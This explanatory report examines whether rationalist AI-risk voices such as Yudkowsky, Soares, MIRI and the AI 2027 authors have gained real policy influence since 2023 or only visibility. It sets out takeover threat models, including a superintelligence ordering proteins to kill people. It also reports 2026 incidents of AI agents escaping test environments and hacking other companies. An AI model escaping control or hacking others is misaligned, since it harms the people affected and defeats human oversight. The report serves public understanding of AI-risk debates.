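# The public return of rationalist AI risk voices since 2023: influence or visibility?

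## Who the rationalist voices are and how influence can be told from visibility

Rationalist AI risk voices are people and organizations who became concerned about the dangers of artificial intelligence through the rationalist community, a network of blogs, forums and institutions that grew up around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s. They were among the first to argue at length that AI might one day kill everyone. By 2022, AI companies, universities and large donors were mostly running the field they had helped to start, and their own role in it had become small. From 2023, several of them reached a mass audience through a magazine article, a bestselling book and a forecast that people in Washington read. Observers disagree about whether this attention has changed what people believe and what officials decide, or has only made some old arguments famous.

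### The community and its worry

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum where people could keep discussing the same subjects: probability, systematic errors in human judgement, and AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought in many more readers with his blog Slate Star Codex, which began in 2013 and continues as Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists want to hold true beliefs and act effectively on them, and they call both "rationality". Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given sum of money or a career can do the most good. Plenty of people in either group, though, would reject the other's label.

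The rationalist community's main AI institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is older than the community. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, the opposite of MIRI's present aim, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities, and it helped to grow the rationalist one partly to have people who would think about alignment.

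The worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the argument as Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make it. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new setting. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as though it wants things, just as a chess engine behaves as though it wants to win. Its goals may match its makers' intentions only in conditions like those of training. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. A system far more capable than people, pursuing some strange goal of its own, would have little reason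 to keep them around, and they would lose a fight with it.

Kraus thinks the argument leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, and what people will do before one exists, such as using weaker AI to help align its successors. Rationalists themselves differ over the odds. TIME (2023) reported Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Five MIRI researchers who answered a 2021 survey gave estimates from 66% to 98% for the chance of a bad outcome.

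### From a founding circle to a profession

In the 2000s, people who wanted to work on alignment had few places to go outside this circle. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It identifies the turning point as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues. That paper set out five problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot check in full. Machine learning researchers could run experiments on these problems with the systems of the day and publish the results without holding any view about extinction.

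This was the start of professionalization, the shift of AI safety towards salaried careers, publications, laboratory teams and large funders. Early landmarks listed in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) include an open letter for safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, the opening of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. By 2021 the field still had no independent conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), but it had regular workshops at the main machine learning conferences, its own laboratories and the interest of philanthropic foundations. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that, as a result, AI companies and well-resourced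 non-profits now do a growing share of the research.

MIRI, by contrast, cut back its outreach after 2013, stopped hosting its public Singularity Summit and concentrated on mathematical research, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2017 it began a new programme, most of it unpublished, to find foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train nearly all modern systems. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The programme had given outsiders little to read, and it had little to offer people working on the safety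 of gradient-descent systems, which kept improving. By then MIRI's budget also depended on professional philanthropy. Roughly two-thirds of the money it had received in 2020, $4.38 million, came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

Rationalists and the AI safety field remained connected. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities had merged into one that sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also say its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organizations. Among the drawbacks, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two from that study, the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a small group's outsized influence on policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)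 reports the complaint that ties to rationalism and effective altruism made the field ideologically uniform. LessWrong had withered by 2015 but recovered after a relaunch in late 2017.

Yudkowsky and MIRI lost some of their say over which problems people worked on. An engineer at an AI company in 2021 might read LessWrong every week and still spend the working day on research that Yudkowsky considered useless. In late 2021 he said that almost everybody in the field was failing to engage with the hard central problems, and that people chose projects they knew would end in a publishable paper.

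On April 1, 2022 he went further and announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In a passage that Kraus quotes, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to improve the odds a little and take satisfaction in that. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubled a minute chance earned one point.

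The date and a teasing final answer left many readers unsure how to take the post. A colleague at MIRI explained soon afterwards, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke, that "0%" was loose talk and that the institute had not given up on reducing the risk. TIME later read the post too literally, as a real change of mission and an estimate of 0%. But the gloom was sincere, and drew replies from people who shared much of it. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but still found the framing depressing and demotivating.

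In the post, Yudkowsky argued for speaking plainly about the danger, even if some people reacted badly. He also thought that plain speaking would not save anyone, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would build the fatal system a year or so later. Both points look different in hindsight. Within a year he was calling in TIME for a worldwide shutdown, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described "broad public communication and policy change" as MIRI's "new top priority".

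### Who counts as a rationalist-origin voice

In this report, a rationalist-origin voice is a person or group whose work on AI risk demonstrably began in the rationalist community, whatever they call themselves now. Labels are less reliable, because some people who learned to think about AI on LessWrong now avoid the word "rationalist", and some critics apply it to anyone who mentions extinction. Agreement with Yudkowsky does not count towards the definition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also warn of extinction, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* calls their public statements in 2023 pivotal, but both came to the subject from long careers in machine learning. Without such a test, the rationalists would get credit for whatever Hinton and Bengio achieved.

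Yudkowsky clearly counts as a rationalist voice. So does Soares, who made his name in AI risk at MIRI, where he became executive director in 2015 and is now president. Scott Alexander also counts, since the rationalist community formed in large part around his blog. His role in the recent publicity is narrower than his fame suggests. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of a 2025 scenario forecast (a dated, concrete story of how AI might develop), he says that he volunteered part-time on the writing and publicity and can take no credit for the forecast.

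Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, is a less obvious case, because most people know him as a former OpenAI employee. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year prediction that appeared on LessWrong. OpenAI hired him a year later. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced AI 2027. His work on the subject began in the rationalist community, so he passes the test. But he can also speak from experience inside a frontier AI company, and an official who agrees to meet him may care only about that. The test can establish where a voice comes from, but not which credential got him the meeting.

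ControlAI, a campaign group that presses legislators to prohibit superintelligence, is a borderline case. Its demand is close to MIRI's, and people near it know the community's writing. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who has worked with the group, discussed the April 2022 post in a recording that *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* summarizes. But the test is where a group's work began, and a shared demand and some shared reading do not show that. ControlAI is therefore better treated as an ally, though if someone documented a rationalist origin for it, whatever it has won from legislators would count as rationalist influence.

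### Visibility, access and influence

It is easy to run together three things that a public campaigner might achieve.

*Visibility* means being seen and heard by many people. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that Yudkowsky's article was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week. Traffic measures how many people opened the page, but not what they thought after reading it.

*Access* means being read or received by people who hold power. In 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking those present for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Such access doesn't prove influence, because a senator can ask for these estimates and still vote as before.

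A person has *influence* when someone believes or decides something differently because of them, even if the result is not what they wanted. The best early example is Yudkowsky's effect on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited him with being "critical in the decision" to start the company, as Alton reports in *The end is nigh*. The remark comes from a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), in which Altman also said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman was needling a critic, so his wording can't be taken entirely at face value. But the journalist Keach Hagey supports another of his claims, that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky shaped the investor Peter Thiel's early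 bets on AI and helped connect DeepMind with him. If this is right, Yudkowsky changed some very large decisions, in the direction he now most regrets.

Influence is much harder to establish than visibility or access, because it involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a senator reads a book about superintelligence and then proposes a ban. The book may have persuaded the senator, or the senator may have already talked to Hinton or seen an alarming incident on the news, and picked up the book afterwards. The senator's own testimony helps, though politicians have reasons for naming one source and not another. Stronger evidence would be a provision in the bill that only the book had proposed, or a shift in the senator's position after reading the book and before anything else could explain it. With the general public, researchers can get better evidence by showing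 an argument to some people and not to others and comparing their answers.

The answer may also differ by audience. The rationalist voices now address the public, governments and AI safety professionals. Any influence they have gained with the public and governments is mostly new rather than "restored". MIRI says it used to spend its time on alignment research and outreach to technical audiences, and Bourgon wrote that at the start of 2023 MIRI would not have predicted the interest he met in the Senate.

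The rationalist voices had much influence to restore only among the professionals and the founders and investors who set up the first AGI companies. These groups have certainly not forgotten Yudkowsky. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which attacks the community's arguments, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him its "central figure". But they are opponents choosing whom to answer, and a researcher can accept that Yudkowsky is the person outsiders argue with and still not take his advice on what to work on.

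## Four views of what the renewed attention amounts to

Observers describe the result of the rationalist voices' return to public life in four ways. The influence view is that the voices have real influence again, because legislators now make demands that used to sound unhinged. The visibility view is that officials read the work and then act as they would have anyway. The events view is that alarming incidents and warnings from inside the AI companies deserve the credit, rather than the campaigners. The harm view is that the attention has done more harm than good. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, and MIRI's own staff have written things that support at least three.

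### The influence view

For years a politician who proposed to ban superintelligence would have looked ridiculous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the change using the Overton window, the range of positions that people regard as politically safe at a given moment. The claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated among AI researchers and on effective altruist forums, but senators seldom made it on the Senate floor. Then, on September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. On September 8, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both the United States and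 the United Kingdom. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that by September 23 progressive Democrats were pushing the ban and Sanders was urging candidates to talk about it.

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in a 2023 TIME article, and MIRI has campaigned for a halt since 2024. Legislators followed, as one would expect if the campaign had worked. In June 2025, well before any bill, Bayesian Investor's *Waking Up to AGI* reported that the Overton window was moving "in key centers of power". The first sign was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forthcoming book by Yudkowsky and Soares about an AI takeover. People in Washington had been reluctant to discuss the subject, but Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed the book.

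In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before the book came out, Soares explains why blunt campaigning should work on officials. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an expert who seems embarrassed by the idea of extinction teaches them to find it embarrassing. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity and that this might begin within three years. Soares concludes that many people who work on AI policy are more timid than the politicians they are trying not to alarm. The story is weaker evidence for the influence view than it seems, because the official was already worried before the dinner and Soares does not say who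 or what had persuaded them.

MIRI chose its tone with this theory in mind. According to the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, only "the full unvarnished message" could motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants, and the institute accepted that some people would discount it or stop inviting it for a while. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, makes a similar argument in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He writes that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or of the extinction risk, yet policy organizations act as if persuasion were the hard part and so worry about looking respectable. If Alfour is right, the gap between visibility and influence is narrower than sceptics suppose, because simply hearing the argument for the first time may move a lawmaker.

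MIRI's own claims are more cautious than its theory. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) told potential donors that several members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking", but added that "it remains to be seen how much this translates into action." In a more upbeat newsletter the next day, MIRI (2025) wrote that "The mission is going well", but again acknowledged that a great deal remained to be done. Because fundraisers have an incentive to overstate their success, the caveat deserves more weight than the claim of influence.

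Opponents also provide some support, mostly through their actions. Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the AI industry, spent millions of dollars to defeat the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had championed AI regulation in New York's state assembly. The libertarian magazine Reason published a detailed attack on the superintelligence ban. People do not usually put this much effort into opposing those they don't take seriously. But Bores championed state regulation rather than a halt, so the industry's spending shows that it fears regulators, not necessarily that it fears Yudkowsky.

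If the influence view is right, some legislators' positions and bills should show signs of the book or the campaigners that nothing else explains. Lawmakers briefed by the campaigners should also have changed their positions more than similar colleagues who were not, though this comparison can mislead because campaigners seek out people who already seem interested.

### The visibility view

The clearest statement of the visibility view comes from a sympathetic commenter in a forum discussion of AI 2027, who warned against overestimating its success. The commenter was impressed that Vice President JD Vance had read it, but said this fell well short of Vance and others in the administration taking it seriously enough to change their actions or priorities, which the commenter guessed was the forecasters' own bar for success. In the commenter's view, a well-researched document can spread only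 so far by itself, and AI 2027 had gone about as far as it could. The unglamorous work that remained was meeting with hundreds of officials and their staff, writing short memos to answer their objections, drafting legislation and building a coalition to back it.

Sanders gave a similar account from inside the Senate. On April 30, 2026, three years after Yudkowsky's article and seven months after the book, he held an online forum on the existential threat from AI. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes him telling viewers, as a senator, that "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". He was scolding his colleagues and may have exaggerated. But his demands are closer to MIRI's than any other senator's, and he was well placed to notice if his colleagues had quietly begun to take the subject seriously.

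Private agreement had not become public commitment either. Soares wrote before the book's release that none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would endorse it publicly. He took their praise as a sign that they were nearly ready. A sceptic can reply that politicians are polite to authors, and that an opinion they will not state publicly is unlikely to decide a vote. In mid-September 2026, after the bill's announcement, Sanders, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the actor Ashley Judd attended an assembly in Washington on the dangers of AI. Janssen found a real desire there to take on the AI companies but could not see how it would turn into concrete action, and the short speeches by House members showed how divided Congress was over what to do.

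Even visibility can fade quickly. In March 2026, six months after the book came out, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that people had stopped talking about the end of the world and had begun using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Visibility also doesn't guarantee persuasion. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, a LessWrong user, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defined superintelligence and gave no reason to think it would kill anyone. In rcc's view, it would only convince viewers that human extinction is bad, which they already knew. Another user thought the advertisement was fine, because many people distrust AI companies and have heard the idea of killer AI before. If so, the advertisement might prompt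 people to act without changing their beliefs, and a survey of beliefs would miss its effect.

If the visibility view is right, officials should mention the book and the forecast in interviews and hearings without changing their votes, budgets or appointments. A single decision that an official made because of the work, and at some sacrifice, would refute the strong form of the view. Finding no such decision would prove less, because ideas can take years to reach a statute, so people who hold this view ought to say how long they would wait before concluding that the work had no influence.

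### The events view

If talk of extinction had died down by March 2026 and was everywhere by September, a year-old book probably didn't revive it. Lichtenberg looks to political conditions for the cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence. More senior people had already said much the same at least four times since 2023, but Lichtenberg writes that Coxon's warning differed in how far it reached and in "the political ground it landed on".

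Opposition to data centres had done much to make the public receptive to warnings about AI. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, hardly anyone was angry with the industry, so he had to rely on the merits of his argument alone. In February and March 2026, three polling trackers found that Americans had moved from an even three-way split on data centres to majority opposition. Voters who resented the industry over their electricity bills were more willing to believe its employees when they called its product dangerous.

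Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, which is that attention can spread through cascades. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and make it more plausible to others. In the related information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what others have visibly done. Either can start with something trivial, such as which accounts share a post first, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of the audience in September 2026 is therefore no evidence about whether the warning was right, and very little evidence about whether three years of campaigning had prepared people to hear it.

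The politicians' stated reasons fit this account well. Sen. Bernie Sanders said, when announcing that he would soon introduce his bill, that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity, Common Dreams reported. An earlier announcement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says there is a "frightening new story" about the technology companies nearly every day. Neither statement depends on a rationalist source.

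The campaigners also attribute much of the renewed attention to events. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon wrote that developments such as the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the Overton window among many groups. In autumn 2026 MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and linked this to Coxon's resignation, calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which marked the book's first anniversary, mentions that a congressman held up a copy in the House, but it mostly recounts what AI systems did that year, including agents that got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. Campaigners who wanted to claim the credit would be unlikely to write this way, though they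 may have chosen the incidents because incidents persuade readers.

The events view has two difficulties. First, Sanders and Casar announced their ban before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted it, although the incidents of the summer may have. Second, events need interpreting. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment can look like a security bug, a defective product or an early case of machines slipping out of human control. People can adopt the third reading only if someone has set it out, and rationalist writers had been doing so for two decades. Some of the insiders may have learned it from them. If an employee first came across the problem on LessWrong and later warned the public about it, that warning would reflect the community's influence even if the public associated it with the company.

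If events and insiders caused the changes in public opinion and political activity, both should jump after incidents and resignations, and change little after the TIME article, the book and AI 2027. Legislators should cite company employees and accidents when they explain their positions. The same shifts should appear in places where hardly anybody has heard of Yudkowsky.

### The harm view

The harm view is really a family of three complaints, and someone may well accept one and reject the others.

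One view is that rationalist writing contributed to a race with China. A critic in a LessWrong discussion argued that readers broadly take AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China, because an arms race drives so much of its plot. The critic said that only an American AI has a chance of turning out safe in the story, so an official can finish it believing that safety and American victory are the same thing. As evidence, the critic cited Vice President Vance, who had read the forecast and, when asked about a pause, worried that China would not pause too. Another participant found this uncharitable, arguing that Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president would even consider a pause. Soares reports the same split among his friends, some of whom heard a man set on a suicidal race, while he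 heard one engaging with the real problem. The remark fits either reading, and choosing between them would require knowing what Vance thought about China and a pause before he read the forecast.

The next complaint is that talk of extinction discredits moderate regulation. Soares describes an argument over SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had wanted a much more demanding bill that was openly about extinction. A friend who had helped draft it thought the outcome proved him wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on American industry or a gift to the established companies, which suggested to him that neither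 had understood the bill to be about extinction. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would look "fishy" asking for annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both theories. His friend later conceded that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, that would not show it could have worked in 2023.

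A ban gives opponents more to attack than a requirement for annual reports does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would outlaw. If that criticism came to discredit every AI safety bill, the campaigners' ambition would set back the moderates. But a legislator who refuses to ban superintelligence may find it easier to vote for compulsory audits, which now look mild by comparison. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone which is larger.

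Some people inside the community have a different worry about credibility. Yudkowsky had said that modern institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, asked why MIRI should then rest its whole case on alignment being hard: "If you're right, then policymakers can't tell that you're right." Dai worried about what would happen if MIRI staked everything on this claim and alignment research then seemed to make progress, and wanted MIRI to give other reasons for slowing down as well.

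The last complaint is that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harm AI is doing now, for instance to workers or to people's privacy. MIRI has partly accommodated people with these priorities by covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction in its daily news service, AI StopWatch. But MIRI says it hopes these subjects will make readers more willing to engage with its views on the long-term danger, and a critic could fairly answer that this treats present harms as bait. Lichtenberg's account of 2026, in which anger about data centres and fear of extinction grew together, is better evidence against the complaint. Sanders also attacks the wealth and power of the AI companies in the same campaign in which he warns about extinction. Concern about extinction could still crowd out present harms elsewhere, for example in the time legislators spend on each subject.

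Each of these complaints needs a different test. If AI 2027 encouraged the race, officials who read it should have become more eager to race. If the campaign for a ban hurt moderate regulation, moderate bills should have lost support after opponents linked them to the ban. If talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, there should have been fewer laws and less press coverage about those harms as that talk increased.

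### Which views fit together

The influence and visibility views contradict each other only when they concern the same people and the same decision. The book may have changed the mind of a representative in Texas while the White House carried on as before, and campaigners may have changed public opinion without influencing officials at all. The visibility view is also compatible with the events view, because a senator could have the book on their desk but have been persuaded by an incident instead.

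People who hold the harm view have to accept that the rationalist voices had some influence, since they cannot consistently argue that these voices wrecked AI policy and also changed nothing. A forecast that made an official more eager to race changed a decision, and so did a campaign that frightened legislators away from a moderate bill. In both cases the influence was in the wrong direction, as it was with Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI.

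The combination of views most worth taking seriously is that rationalist influence and events both contributed to the renewed attention. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that more and more people were already admitting they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation greatly accelerated this preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they had kept private because they see others reveal it first. On this account, people must have already held the opinion before an insider could prompt them to admit it, and rationalist writing may have helped persuade them.

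Campaigners can also prepare for events they do not cause. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) argues that a serious enough accident could give governments the will to pass something much larger than the current bills, and that someone should have an ambitious text ready. Candidates include MIRI's draft treaty and ControlAI's draft law. Campaigners would then influence what governments did, although the timing would depend on events. Such influence still conflicts with the strict form of the events view, in which legislators would have written the same laws had MIRI never existed.

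### The cruxes

Six questions separate these views.

1. Did public beliefs about AI risk change, and did the rationalist voices change them? Many people can recognize an argument without believing it, and people can come to fear AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. MIRI reports a survey taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, which at least measures beliefs, though in an audience that had chosen to come.

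2. Did officials decide anything differently? Praise, meetings and a copy of the book held up in Congress are all compatible with the visibility view.

3. Do the bills carry the campaigners' ideas? A bill can mention catastrophic risk and ask for nothing more than reports. Of the federal bills that ethanelasky surveyed in November 2026, most were more modest than a pause or even a managed slowdown, and only the Sanders–Casar bill went much further. The source of particular provisions matters more than the number of bills.

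4. Do events explain the change? Timing can help, especially where opinion moved before an incident or stayed flat after a publication. But the strict events view is a claim about a world without the campaigners, and a sequence of dates can only make it more or less likely.

5. Did AI safety professionals come to think more highly of the rationalist voices? It is easy to mistake agreement for regard. *The current bottleneck is political will*, for example, tells professionals that politics now limits safety more than research does, which is close to MIRI's position. But it leans on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's world and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. A researcher could accept all of this without thinking any better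 of Yudkowsky.

6. What did the backlash cost? Hostile articles and political spending show that opponents noticed the campaign. The costs that matter are the measures that failed because of it and the officials it pushed the other way, and they have to be set against whatever it won.

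## The 2023 call for a shutdown and MIRI's turn to campaigning

Yudkowsky returned to wide public attention on February 20, 2023, when the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview with him, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Five weeks later he called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and by the end of the year MIRI had reorganized around that demand.

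### From a podcast to TIME

The Bankless hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky answered that ChatGPT wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He worried instead about the money going into the field, because even if investors wasted most of it, the rest would probably achieve something.

Yudkowsky explained superintelligence with an analogy familiar to investors. An ordinary person can't reliably beat the market price of Microsoft stock, because the price already reflects whatever that person knows. He said a superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity on every subject, so anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be wrong. He expected trouble to start when some laboratory's AI became good enough to build the next AI. A smart system would not announce itself,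 he said, and might email instructions to a company that makes proteins to order, then pay an unsuspecting person to mix the results. When Adams asked what people would notice, Yudkowsky said that mostly they would be dead.

The hosts dropped the rest of their agenda. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams told listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis, and compared Yudkowsky's candour to that of a doctor delivering a terminal diagnosis. Bankless later ran a rebuttal, *We're Not Going to Die*, with the economist Robin Hanson, who had blogged alongside Yudkowsky in the 2000s.

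The interview led to the TIME article because it changed what Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected from outsiders. He had assumed that hardly anyone would support stopping AI. But the response to the interview was better than MIRI had expected, and friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of AI's danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. The day after the article appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he had hoped to achieve, since governments were unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky said he had no clever plan. He still thought a treaty very unlikely, but it seemed to him foolish and undignified not even to say what ought to be done.

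### What he asked for

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. On March 29, 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

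His main objection was that six months was far too short. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected nobody to survive this one. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. He also thought the letter was wrong to focus on AI that could compete with humans. He feared what would happen once AI surpassed them, and he thought a laboratory might pass that point without noticing.

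Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and track every GPU sold. They would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Armies and governments would get no exemption. He wanted to exempt AI trained only for biology, because he hoped people would use the moratorium to make humans more intelligent, but he said he would drop even that exemption if it complicated the agreement. He told Patel that a few more years of alignment research would not be enough.

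Patel asked whether this was crying wolf, since the systems of 2023 were not dangerous, and why campaigners should not save their one chance for GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems would not end the world and thought GPT-5 probably would not either. But he argued that nobody could know in advance how capable the next model would be. Meanwhile, companies would build the current models into everything, which would make a shutdown harder technically and politically. A limit set later would also start from a higher level and leave less room for algorithms to improve before they became dangerous.

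The article also described a message to Yudkowsky from his partner. She wrote that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth on the same day that she herself saw how well GPT-4 did on standardized tests, and that it was all going too fast. Yudkowsky wrote that when the people closest to the subject were grieving over whether a child would grow up, they were past the point of playing political chess over a six-month pause.

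### Airstrikes and the charge of violence

Most of the hostile reaction was to a few sentences on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary.

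Critics said that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they would not stop their research. He answered in two addenda, on March 30 and 31. In the first he argued that every law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He said he had written openly about force because George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him that it is dishonest for a writer to hide the force behind a policy. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He might think a city's planning rules were wrong and still condemn anyone who shot a councillor over them.

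The second addendum dealt with nuclear weapons. He had written that allies should bomb a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but not that they should use nuclear weapons first, and he still supported the taboo against doing so. He wanted governments to state in advance what they would attack, because he believed that vagueness on such matters had helped to start both world wars.

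Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point, because the article proposes no nuclear threats. Vice's headline is harder to dismiss, because he put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he meant that the exchange would be the lesser evil. The comparison with policing also works less well for a country that never signed the treaty. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that join them and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

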